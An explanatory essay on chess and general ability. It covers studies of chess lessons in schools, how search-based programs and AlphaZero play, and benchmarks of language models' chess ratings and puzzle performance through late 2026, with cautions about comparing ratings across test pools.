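These experiments are less decisive than their design suggests. Most children could solve only one or two of the six problems, so the test was poor at detecting small improvements. The second experiment had only one class per activity, so it could not separate the effect of Go from the effect of being in that class. Neither experiment showed that the extra enthusiasm raised scores, because the pupils who played no game did at least as well as those who learned checkers or Go. The results count against a large benefit from chess, but they do not show that enthusiasm explains the earlier average of 0.34.

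### The English trial

In the largest experiment, the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research on schools, tested chess lessons in 100 English schools with 4,009 pupils. Randomly chosen classes of children aged nine and ten had 30 hours of chess in the 2013/14 school year, usually in place of music or physical education, while the other classes kept their normal timetable. Experienced players from the charity Chess in Schools and Communities taught the lessons.

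*Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016) compared the two groups' results in national examinations a year after the lessons ended. It found no evidence of a benefit in mathematics, reading or science, either overall or among children eligible for free school meals, the usual marker of low family income. Half the children said they liked the lessons a lot, and only 8 percent disliked them.

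A trial that finds no difference may still have missed a small one. Pupils at the same school tend to score alike, which reduces the information that 4,000 pupils provide. If 15 percent of the variance in scores lies between schools and half of the schools taught chess, a rough calculation gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.16 standard deviations, and somewhat less once the analysis allows for pupils' earlier results. The trial could therefore have missed a lasting benefit of 0.1, but a benefit of 0.38, the earlier average for mathematics, should have been clear.

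Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, doubted that the trial settled the matter. Foley worked for Chess in Schools and Communities, which had run the lessons. They objected, among other things, that the examination was too easy to reveal an improvement. The average mark in mathematics was 70 percent, and about half of the pupils scored above 75. But the standard deviation was 20 points, so an effect of 0.38 standard deviations would have raised marks by less than 8 points, and most pupils had room for that. An easy examination could have made such an effect look smaller but probably would not have hidden it completely.

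Their other main objection is that the English pupils were tested a year after the lessons, while most earlier studies tested children soon afterwards. Chess may therefore have given the English pupils a short-lived benefit that nobody measured. This is a fair point, but a child whose reasoning or concentration had really improved would presumably still have some of that advantage a year later, whereas the effect of a burst of enthusiasm might well have worn off.

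Thirty hours may also be too few. In the pooled studies, longer courses had larger effects, by about 0.004 standard deviations per extra hour. This is weak evidence that more lessons would work, since schools that commit to a long course may differ from others in many ways. Sala and colleagues put the minimum for a meaningful benefit at 25 to 30 hours. In *School Chess Fails PR Test*, the grandmaster Ian Rogers calls 30 hours a tiny amount from which to expect better exam results a year later, but adds that it is probably the most that many schools would allow. Nobody has run a trial of this size with several hundred hours of lessons, so the English result applies only to beginners.

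Teaching also varied. Jerrim and colleagues report that some tutors struggled to keep a whole class engaged, and that lessons seemed to work less well when the regular teacher did not join in. Rogers contrasts this with a Hungarian programme by the former top player Judit Polgár, in which ordinary teachers use chess to teach parts of mathematics and culture rather than to produce strong players. Sala and colleagues similarly recommend lessons built around what chess and mathematics share, citing work by Trinchero and Sala (2016) on teaching heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving problems. Such lessons may well improve pupils' mathematics more, but their success would support Thorndike and Woodworth, because the pupils would be practising mathematical skills with chess pieces.

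Four months after their paper with Foley, Sala and Gobet treated the English result more favourably in their report on the Italian experiments. They noted that the English chess pupils had shown no advantage, "not even placebo effects", and took this as support for the view that far transfer is difficult.

### Evidence for a benefit

Some experiments have found benefits from chess. Chess in Schools and Communities' *Research* page, which naturally presents the game favourably, lists a 2015 study by Kamilla Gumede and Michael Rosholm in which children who swapped one mathematics lesson a week for chess did better in mathematics tests. It also lists a 2021 study by Meloni and Fanari with an active control group, in which children who had 30 hours of chess improved at mathematical problems compared with children who had 30 hours of sport. Sport matches chess for novelty and fun, but few children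 or teachers expect it to help with mathematics, so the two groups may still have had different expectations.

A randomised experiment in Bangladesh is harder to dismiss. IEU's *Playing chess reduces risk aversion in children*, an article from an Australian education union, reports that Asadul Islam, Wang-Sheng Lee and Aaron Nicholas arranged 30 hours of chess over three weeks for fifth-year pupils who had never played. The children became more willing to take risks. This is a change in attitude, not ability, but the charity's summary of the same study also mentions better mathematics scores. Chess lessons may therefore help in some settings, perhaps where they are intensive or where ordinary teaching offers less.

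More recent studies have weaker designs. In *Research on the application of chess teaching in the intellectual development*, Ye (2025) compared groups of young children within two kindergartens and found that those who learned chess improved more in attention, memory, logical thinking, patience, self-discipline, mathematics and reading. The children were not randomly assigned, and a gain on every measure is what one would expect if the groups differed in something besides chess. In *Chess classes and executive function skills in 5–6 years old children*, Yakushina, Chichinina and Dolgikh (2025) found better memory for visual and spatial information among 44 preschoolers who attended chess classes than among 44 who did not. They tested the children only once, so children who already had better memories may have been more likely to join the classes.

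In *Investigating the Relationship Between Chess in Schools and Standardised Literacy and Numeracy*, Gardiner (2025) reviewed 393 studies and found little research on whether children who get beyond the beginner stage do better at school. If 30 hours of chess is too few, these are the right children to study. But they have chosen to keep playing, so even a strong link with school results would not show which came first.

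The broadest evidence on transfer comes from *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019), a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of existing meta-analyses. It covered working-memory exercises, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. Far transfer was small or absent overall. Once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and publication bias, the average effect was zero, with no real variation between kinds of training or age groups.

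Small samples help explain why so many earlier researchers reported success. A typical group in this research has about 20 people, but an experiment needs about 175 per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. With only 20, an effect has to look implausibly large to be statistically significant, and journals prefer to publish significant results. The chess studies were bigger, averaging about 218 pupils each, so this problem probably inflated their results less.

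The conclusion that learning chess has no effect on other skills is mostly inferred from similar activities, because hardly any chess studies had active control groups. Sala and Gobet also wrote or co-wrote most of the reviews that reach this conclusion. The English trial is so important partly because another team ran it and also found no lasting benefit.

### What practice does to a score

Chess skill can correlate with intelligence even if learning chess doesn't change intelligence. For example, taller people can usually reach higher, but standing on a box extends a person's reach without making them taller. Estimating someone's height from their reach therefore requires knowing whether they are standing on a box.

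A chess score is weaker evidence of general ability when it comes from long practice. Suppose that 10 extra IQ points add 4 points to a child's score on a chess test, that 200 hours of practice also add 4 points, and that nothing else affects the score. If two children both score 40, one after 50 hours of practice and the other after 250, the first child's IQ must be 10 points higher. Likewise, a language model's chess score is weaker evidence of general ability if the model has trained on chess games.

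If every child in a school practised for an extra 200 hours, all their scores would rise by 4 points. Their order would stay the same, so the test would rank them by intelligence as well as before. The scores would be misleading only in comparisons with children from a school that had not practised.

Unequal practice does more damage. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, which is worth 6 points on this test. If practice is unrelated to IQ and has a standard deviation of 200 hours, worth 4 points, the correlation between IQ and the chess score is

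6 / √(6² + 4²) ≈ 0.83.

If some children then start to practise far more than others, so that the standard deviation of practice rises to 600 hours, or 12 points, the correlation becomes

6 / √(6² + 12²) ≈ 0.45.

The test has not changed, and the children are exactly as intelligent as they were before.

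## How machines mastered chess without wider ability

Human chess players differ in talent and practice, but they all find their moves with much the same kind of brain. Computers use different methods. For decades the strongest chess programs relied on *minimax search*, a procedure simple enough to carry out by hand on a small example.

### Searching a tree of moves

Suppose White can play one of three moves, A, B or C, and Black has three possible replies to each, giving nine positions. The program scores each position in pawns, so +3 means White is the equivalent of three pawns ahead.

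| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +1 | +8 | +6 | +1 |
| C | +7 | +2 | +9 | +2 |

Only C can lead to White's best position, worth +9, but Black chooses the reply and will pick the one that leaves White with +2. Minimax therefore gives each of White's moves the lowest score that Black can force, then picks the move with the highest score, which here is A, at +3. In a deeper tree, the program works backwards from the final positions, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

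*Alpha-beta pruning* finds the same value with less work. After scoring all three replies to A, the program has found that White can get +3. It then scores the first reply to B at +1. Since Black could play that reply, B can't be worth more than +1, and the program skips the other two. The first reply to C scores +7, so C could still be better than A. The second scores +2, so the program rejects C and skips the third reply, the +9. It scores six positions instead of nine.

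The saving depends on the order. A program that started with B, went on to C and came to A last would have to score all nine. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, gives a formula for the best case. With w possible moves at each turn and d turns, minimax scores w<sup>d</sup> final positions. If d is even, alpha-beta can manage with

2 × w<sup>d/2</sup> − 1.

In the best case, the program evaluates 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 final positions in the small tree. With ten moves at each of six turns, the number falls from 1,000,000 to 1,999, so the same computer can look about twice as far ahead. Good programs come close to the best case because the first move they try is the best one in more than 90 percent of positions.

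The scores themselves come from an *evaluation function*. A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and estimates who is ahead. It does this by adding up features of the position, each multiplied by a weight:

score = c<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>f<sub>n</sub>.

The most important feature is material. A pawn traditionally counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. If White has a queen, a rook and five pawns (19) against two rooks, a bishop and four pawns (17), White leads by 2. If the program also gives 0.1 for each available move, and White has five fewer moves than Black, White's lead drops to 1.5.

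These estimates can be badly wrong. If the search stops just after White's queen takes a pawn, the program counts the pawn as a gain, even if Black can take the queen on the next move. Programmers call this the *horizon effect*, and they reduce it by following exchanges of pieces to their end.

As Ensmenger points out, the evaluation function is the only part of the search that takes much knowledge of chess. The rest is generating moves and comparing numbers. The same search can play checkers if a programmer supplies the rules and a new evaluation function, since the chess one assigns values to pieces that checkers doesn't have. But it can't help someone decide how to make up with her sister after a quarrel, because nobody can list everything she could do, work out exactly what would follow from each choice, or score the result.

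### Deep Blue

On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov, who had beaten an earlier version the year before, resigned the last game after only 19 moves. The machine had 480 custom chess chips and, according to Ensmenger, searched six to eight moves ahead on average. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, writes that it examined 200 million positions a second, while Kasparov examined two.

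After the earlier match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written just after Kasparov's defeat, McDermott (1997) admitted he was wrong but still judged the machine unintelligent, because it was so narrow. It could win a game but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won.

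Many commentators gave a different reason, that Deep Blue only searched "blindly" and did not understand chess. McDermott thought this was a bad argument because any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of single neurons. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. We call the result insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, but a computer doing the same thing would seem to be mechanically working through a list.

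This seems right, so the case against Deep Blue has to rest on how little its steps could do besides play chess, not on how mechanical they were.

### What the tournaments rewarded

Chess programs could have developed differently. In 1950, Shannon described one approach that examined every move to a fixed depth and another that followed only promising moves, as people do. He preferred the selective approach and expected the exhaustive one to be slow and weak. But according to Ensmenger, programmers almost completely abandoned selective search after an exhaustive program, Chess 4.0, won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s.

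Exhaustive search was easy to program, and a 1976 version for home computers fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Amateurs could change one part of a program without breaking the rest. Most importantly, exhaustive search improved whenever computers did. Ensmenger describes this improvement as linear, which overstates it. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking one half-move further ahead multiplies the work by about 5.5 (the square root of 30), even in the best case for alpha-beta pruning. But computers were getting faster so quickly that programs kept gaining rating points anyway.

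In about 1993, *Computer Chess*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, extrapolated from steady gains in chess ratings to predict that the best programs would overtake the best humans in 1997. The programs had been gaining 40 rating points a year and the humans about two. The article also considered what a victory over the champion would mean for other areas of AI and concluded, "Sadly, not much." It argued that brute force might help with other board games but would not extend to robotics or to programs that give expert advice. Both forecasts held up. The rating scale was a good basis for predicting when machines would win at chess, but it gave no indication of what else they would be able to do.

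Ensmenger argues that the rating scale helped misdirect the field. Tournaments and ratings let chess programmers show steady progress, which researchers working on language or reasoning could not do, so the field focused on winning. Newell and Simon had wanted a program that made good moves for the right reasons, as a way of studying human thought. In Ensmenger's view, computer chess abandoned that goal and produced few fundamental insights into thinking or computation.

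John McCarthy made the same complaint a month after the match in *AI as Sport*, a book review for *Science* (McCarthy, 1997). He compared computer chess to what genetics would be if researchers had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He listed three things human players do that programs would need to do for harder problems. People consider only promising moves. They reject a move because it resembles one that failed in a similar position. They also divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and think about each before combining them. Early programs had done some selecting, and a Soviet program had used such resemblances, but programmers dropped both methods when raw speed proved more successful.

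McCarthy wanted tournaments with strict limits on computing power, such as one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers could win only with better ideas. He also noted that some researchers were still using chess to test ideas. One study found that chess books teach readers how to tell whether one position is better than another in certain endgames, rather than a procedure for winning them. Funders were less keen on such work. When McCarthy told an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that a student's chess program contributed to the recognition of complex patterns, the official asked that the student "kindly not acknowledge our support".

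Schaeffer is much kinder. He calls computer games one of AI's most successful research areas, and credits better understanding and new algorithms as well as faster hardware. Alpha-beta pruning is an insight about computation, and the result on its best case is a theoretical one. Schaeffer had been more critical in 1989, when he and Mikhail Donskoy called it unfortunate that computer chess had been given such a powerful idea so early.

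The criticism that researchers learned little about thinking from chess is harder to rebut. But tournaments were not entirely to blame, since the selective programs lost partly because they kept discarding good moves. Nobody then knew how to make a computer choose moves as well as a master does, and researchers would not have learned how from a ban on fast hardware.

### One method, three players

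Twenty years after Deep Blue, the AI company DeepMind built a program that did choose well. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this program, AlphaZero, which started out knowing only the rules of a game. Instead of a handmade evaluation function, it used a *neural network*, a very large formula whose numbers are set by training.

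The network takes in a position and produces two things. One is a probability for each legal move, which tells the search where to look. The other is a prediction of the result, v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. At first both are random. The program then plays against itself, using the network to guide its search, and after each game the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual result, z. The error is

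(z − v)<sup>2</sup>.

If the network rated a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64. Training adjusts the network to make such errors smaller and to move its probabilities towards the moves the search favoured. A better network improves the search, which produces better examples for the next round of training.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess engine of the time, after four hours of training. In a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost six and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018). It also beat the best programs at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

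AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues call this approach arguably more "human-like" and closer to what Shannon originally proposed. It also confirms McCarthy's belief that a champion could manage with far less calculation, at least during the game. But to train it, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate the practice games.

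The complaint that game programs are narrow still applies to AlphaZero, even though its learning procedure, network design and nearly all its settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random numbers every time, and each copy learned only that game. According to Plaat, a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

A *general method* can produce systems for many different tasks, while a *general system* can itself do many different tasks. AlphaZero is a general method, but the network it trains to play chess is not a general system. The method is like a machine that can cut a key for almost any front door, and the network is like one of those keys, which opens only one door.

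A method is more general when people have to redo less for each new task. Minimax with alpha-beta had some generality too, since the leading shogi program used it, but programmers first had to add a great deal of knowledge about shogi. AlphaZero needed little more than the rules, but its three successes came in games with two players, no hidden information, known rules and a clear result. Silver and colleagues themselves wrote that AI systems which master one skill often fail when the task changes even slightly.

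The method did spread to other problems. Plaat describes MuZero, a successor that learned its own model of how a game works and could play both Atari video games and board games. Self-play also helped produce strong programs for poker and the video game StarCraft. In 2022 DeepMind recast the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) as a single-player game, and trained a version of AlphaZero to play it. Two years later, DeepMind applied similar training to mathematical proofs in its AlphaProof system, using a proof-checking program to decide whether each step was valid.

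Shannon's hope that the techniques would carry over to other problems has partly come true, though it took learning as well as search. But in each case someone first had to find or build a version of the problem with permitted moves and a way to score the outcome. For mathematics, engineers used the same method to train a different system rather than extending the one that played chess.

### Routes around an ability

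The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whom Ensmenger quotes, used to think chess required thought. Deep Blue convinced him that a player can "bypass deep thinking", just as an aeroplane can fly without flapping its wings. McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite, that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies.

A task is evidence of an ability only if the systems being tested cannot do it without that ability. Someone who knew only birds might take flight as a sign of strong chest muscles, but aeroplanes fly without them. Similarly, Deep Blue really did play chess, but it did so without wider ability.

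Whether such a route exists depends on who or what is taking the test. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, gives the example of repeating a string of digits. The number of digits a child can repeat correlates well with the child's other intellectual abilities, perhaps because it reflects how much information the child can work with at once. Even the simplest computer can repeat millions of digits, but this doesn't show that it is good at anything else.

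The test works for children because their minds are built alike. McCarthy cites the psychologist Arthur Jensen's suggestion that all normal people have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantities, which McCarthy takes to be speed, short-term memory and the ability to form lasting memories. If so, a score on a test that draws on one of those quantities also helps predict performance on other tasks that need it. McCarthy thought computers had plenty of speed and memory, but only the mechanisms that programmers understood well enough to build in. A machine with one human ability might therefore lack the others that usually accompany it in people.

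Solving a chess puzzle can be evidence of general planning ability in a person but not in a machine. Suppose that 80 percent of people who are good at planning can solve a certain puzzle, compared with 20 percent of people who are bad at planning. If a stranger solves it, the odds that she is good at planning quadruple. Now suppose that any computer running alpha-beta search solves the puzzle, whether or not it can plan anything else. The computer's success leaves the odds that it can plan other things unchanged, so the puzzle can't be used to find out whether it can.

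McDermott's argument makes it harder to say when a program has bypassed the ability a task was meant to test, because any method looks mechanical when examined closely. One practical check is to change the task in a way that should barely affect anyone who has the ability. McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He expected that people would play almost as well as before, because they would divide the board into regions, but that programs would no longer be able to search deeply.

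He may have exaggerated the damage. If the wider board raises the number of legal moves from 40 to 160, a program that could search 12 half-moves ahead could still search almost nine in the same time, assuming the best case for alpha-beta on both boards. But the check is sensible, and it doesn't require deciding whether the machine really thinks.

Choosing a harder task is less reliable. Go allows up to 361 moves in a position, too many for the kind of search Deep Blue used, and McCarthy believed that a program would have to divide the board into parts to play it well. In 2016 AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaZero, beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one. It combined trained neural networks with a search that samples promising lines of play, and DeepMind had not programmed it to divide the board. Go's difficulty had ruled out one way to win without general ability but not another,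 which hardly anyone had expected to work so soon.

Deep Blue's method was easy to identify because its engineers had written the procedure themselves. AlphaZero learned the numbers in its networks through training, and working out from them how it chooses a move is a research problem.

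## How well general-purpose language models play chess

The network that DeepMind trained on chess plays better than any person but can do nothing else. By contrast, the best language models were approaching expert level in mathematics and programming by 2025, yet most could not reliably beat a chess opponent that moved at random. They have improved quickly since then, and the best now play about as well as a strong club player. A model's measured strength still depends heavily on who tests it and how.

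### The results of 2025

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models, first against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Each model played 30 games as Black. On its turn, it could ask for a diagram of the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. It got no record of earlier moves. A model lost if it gave three invalid replies to the same request or used up ten exchanges without moving.

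Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer, won 45 percent of their games on average, compared with 0.7 percent for the other models. The other models lost mostly because they failed to make a valid move within the allowed number of tries, which happened in 72 percent of their games. The random mover checkmated them in only 2.8 percent.

The better models then faced Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. Kolasani and colleagues treated each strength level as an opponent with a known rating and looked for the model rating that best fitted the results. If a model takes 80 percent of the points from an opponent rated 500, for example, the Elo formula puts the model at

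500 + 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 741.

The strongest model in this test was OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting. Its rating of 758 is slightly above the average on chess.com, whose ratings the engine's levels follow. After 30 games, the margin of error is about 155 points either way.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had 13 language models play more than 800 games against each other, a program that picks moves at random, and an engine called Maia-1100. Researchers trained Maia-1100 to imitate people rated 1100, but its own rating on the chess website Lichess is about 1600, which Liu and colleagues call roughly average for human players. No language model beat it. Some did worse than the random program, mainly because they forfeited games by failing to produce legal moves. On 1,008 Lichess puzzles, Maia-1100 solved 75 percent and o3 solved 56 percent, while no other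 language model reached 15 percent.

### The record up to late 2026

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, where language models play each other in public. According to Chessdom, o3 won the opening exhibition, a knockout among eight models. A few games can decide a knockout, so the organisers based the permanent rankings on matches between every pair of models. Google said in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that each pair would play over a hundred matches, but the organisers' statement in Chessdom gives the number as 40 or more. The models received only text, with no tools and no software to check their moves.

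By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Game Arena chess rankings, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) writes that such models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do, and cites their written reasoning about pawn structure and king safety. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The written reasoning shows that the models can use relevant chess concepts, but it is weaker evidence of how they choose a move.

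Another ranking, the AI Chess Leaderboard, had different leaders in April 2026 depending on the format. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first in the "reasoning" format, at 1869, and Gemini 3 Pro first in the "continuation" format, at 1810.

The most recent ratings come from ChessBenchLLM, a live leaderboard that includes models released as late as November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the language models at 2243, but it has played only 13 games, so its true rating could plausibly be anywhere from about 2040 to 2450. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996 after 61 games, with a margin of about 100 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1867 after 11 games. All three rank above Maia-1100 (1628) and Maia-1900 (1816). ChessArena's finding that none of its 13 models could beat an imitation of an average amateur therefore no longer describes the leading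 models.

These are Lichess ratings, which run higher than international chess federation (FIDE) ratings. ChessBenchLLM estimates that 2243 on Lichess corresponds to about 2130 FIDE, and 1996 to about 1760. The developer expects the models to do worse against people than their ratings imply, because people are better at finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly.

### One model, three ratings

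The same model can have very different ratings on different leaderboards. Three of them tested o3.

| Test | o3 | Maia-1100 | Random mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM CHESS (o3 at its low setting) | 758 | not in the test | no fixed rating |
| ChessArena | 1948 | 2220 | 1524 |
| ChessBenchLLM | 1334 | 1628 | 400 |

An Elo rating has meaning only in relation to the other players in the same pool, because only differences between ratings matter. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the continuing online version of LLM CHESS, therefore warns readers not to compare ratings from different pools. Someone who compared only the first column might mistake o3 for a beginner or an expert.

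Rating differences between players in the same pool are more informative than the ratings themselves. ChessArena puts o3 272 points below Maia-1100, and ChessBenchLLM puts it 294 points below. The near match is partly luck, since o3 played fewer than 30 games in each, but the two tests agree much better on this gap than on o3's rating, which is 1948 in one and 1334 in the other.

The gap between o3 and the random mover is 424 points in ChessArena but 934 in ChessBenchLLM. ChessBenchLLM assigned the random mover a rating of 400, the lowest that Lichess allows. ChessArena based the random mover's rating on its game results, some of which were wins against models that forfeited. The lower end of these scales therefore reflects rating conventions and rule-breaking as well as chess skill.

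### Tracking the board, following the format and planning

To win a game, a model has to track the positions of the pieces, reply in a form that the software accepts, and find good moves. The test conditions determine how much each ability affects the result.

Giving a model a list of the legal moves removes much of the need to track the board. Liu and colleagues gave models 1,000 positions and asked for one move in each. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose a legal move 10 percent of the time without a list and 96 percent of the time with one. Even with the list, it picked one of the three best moves in only 13 percent of positions, slightly less often than a player choosing at random.

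The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 shows the same gap between knowing the rules and playing well. When asked about single pieces on a board, it identified every one, and 99 percent of the moves it listed for them were legal. But when given a list of legal moves, it chose one of the top three moves in only 33 percent of positions, compared with 59 percent for o3. Maia-1100 managed 78 percent without a list. DeepSeek-R1's low score therefore reflects poor judgement of moves more than trouble reading the board.

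Language models have more trouble tracking a chess position when they aren't shown the board. When DeepSeek-R1 had to work out the position from the record of moves, the share of its moves that were legal fell from 83 to 45 percent. The share for o3 fell only from 98 to 87 percent.

Kolasani and colleagues varied the format of games against an opponent that moved at random, scoring models from 0 (every game lost) to 100 (every game won). Under the standard rules, which required the model to use a three-option menu, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 73 at its low setting. It scored 97 when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, so that it only had to reply with a move. Much of its apparent weakness at chess had therefore been difficulty using the menu.

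The format can also change how models compare. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the option of asking for legal moves, o4-mini's score rose from 73 to 87, while that of xAI's Grok 3 Mini fell from 62 to 37, widening the gap between them to 50 points. The figures are rough, with 30 games per condition, but adding a constant to every model's score cannot correct for a change that helps one model and hurts another.

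The penalty for illegal moves matters because small error rates add up over a game. On ChessBenchLLM, a model gets one warning, and a second illegal move loses. Gemini 3 Pro's first choice is legal 95.2 percent of the time at its medium reasoning setting and 99.7 percent at its high setting. If errors strike at random and two in a game mean a loss, the chance of getting through n moves with a legal-move rate of q is

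q<sup>n</sup> + n(1 − q)q<sup>n−1</sup>.

Over 40 moves, the model has about a 42 percent chance of making no illegal moves at the medium reasoning setting and a 99 percent chance at the high setting. Even if its legal moves were equally good at both settings, it would forfeit more than half of its long games at medium and almost none at high. Its actual ratings are 623 at medium and 1963 at high. Longer reasoning probably improves its planning too, but a rating cannot separate better planning from fewer illegal moves.

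Finally, testers have to decide what counts as part of the player. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes Queen, a system from Princeton University with a rating of 2697. A network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero processes the board position, and a small language model turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. Without the engine's network, the language model has a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games. The 2697 rating is fair for Queen as a whole, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of what a language model can do alone.

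### Epoch AI's puzzles

Puzzles avoid some of these problems because a model makes only one move in each, so an error cannot ruin a whole game. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark of 100 positions, each with a single best move. The group describes the broader significance of chess as low but thinks the puzzles plausibly measure parts of reasoning such as spatial reasoning and planning.

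A program generated the positions by playing the first six moves of each game at random, then letting Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. It then used full-strength Stockfish to find positions with one best move that the weaker version had missed. It discarded those where the answer was an obvious capture, such as taking an undefended piece. This produced about one usable puzzle for every five games.

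With this method, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers, because the positions appear nowhere else and the random openings lead to unfamiliar games. The method also selects moves that are easy to overlook. A model receives the position as a line of text, can write up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) to work out its answer, and gets credit only for the exact move. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random guess would be right about 3 percent of the time.

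When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40 percent of it. In October 2026 the auditing organisation Generality Labs reviewed and approved the benchmark, but found that several versions of Claude often used up their allowance without submitting a move. The benchmark had counted those cases as wrong answers, so its scores partly measured whether a model stopped thinking in time. Version 2, released on 14 October, prompts a model to continue if it stops early and requires an immediate move if the allowance runs out.

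Epoch AI reran every model it could and found broadly similar scores, but not similar enough to combine results from the two versions, so it no longer displays the old scores. The 40 percent figure therefore reflects how models performed a year ago. The newest models very probably do better, given how much their ratings in full games have risen.

Epoch AI also tested five human players on random samples of 20 puzzles each.

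| Player | Rating | Correct | Average minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 |
| B | 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 |
| D | 1700 | 47% (of 19) | 6.5 |
| E | 2000 (online) | 40% | 6.8 |

Even strong players miss many of these puzzles when they spend only a few minutes on each. The sampled puzzles were also somewhat harder than the rest, since AI models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on them than on the full set. So all five people probably did at least as well as the best model of December 2025.

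The human scores are too imprecise to show whether the puzzles measure chess skill. With 20 puzzles, a score of 75 percent is compatible with a true success rate from about 53 to 89 percent, and a score of 40 percent with one from about 22 to 61 percent. Player B solved 50 percent more puzzles than player C despite having a much lower rating. That could be chance, or solving the puzzles might depend on something other than what wins games.

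### The old model that played too well

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September 2023, plays chess far better than GPT-4, which is newer in design and much better at almost everything else. On ChessBenchLLM, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has a rating of 1643 after 118 games, slightly higher than Maia-1100, while GPT-4 has a rating of 6. The ordinary chat version of GPT-3.5 is rated −500, which is possible because the leaderboard sets no minimum. Taken literally, the gap between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and GPT-4 means that GPT-4 would score about one point in every 12,000 games against the older model.

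The most likely explanation is the way people record chess games. A standard record lists the moves in order, as in "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", and the internet contains a vast number of them. OpenAI built gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to continue text, whereas it trained GPT-4 to hold conversations. In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play chess when it received the game in this notation, and continuing a game record is very close to what it was trained to do. It is less clear why chat models lost the skill or never showed it.

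Liu and colleagues attribute the model's play to memorised patterns rather than reasoning. The model cannot have memorised whole games, because most games soon reach positions nobody has recorded. It may have learned something more like the chunks that Chase and Simon found in human masters, which let a player recognise a good move without calculating much. If so, the model had real chess skill, but that skill was almost no evidence of its other abilities.

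The anomaly has mostly disappeared, since the best reasoning models have now overtaken gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Among models that do not reason before they move, however, it still leads the table by nearly 1,000 points. Ranking models' general ability by chess would place it above o3 and above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

### Do chess ratings follow general capability?

Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between their chess scores and scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* allows a broader comparison because it combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The table compares ten models' index scores with their ChessBenchLLM ratings at each model's highest reasoning setting. The index scores for three recent models come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software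 engineering*. Those for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are for their more powerful Pro versions.

| Model | Epoch AI index | Chess rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 1996 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 1164 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 1495 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 161.7 | 501 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 158.6 | 1148 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 155.1 | 1072 | 62 |
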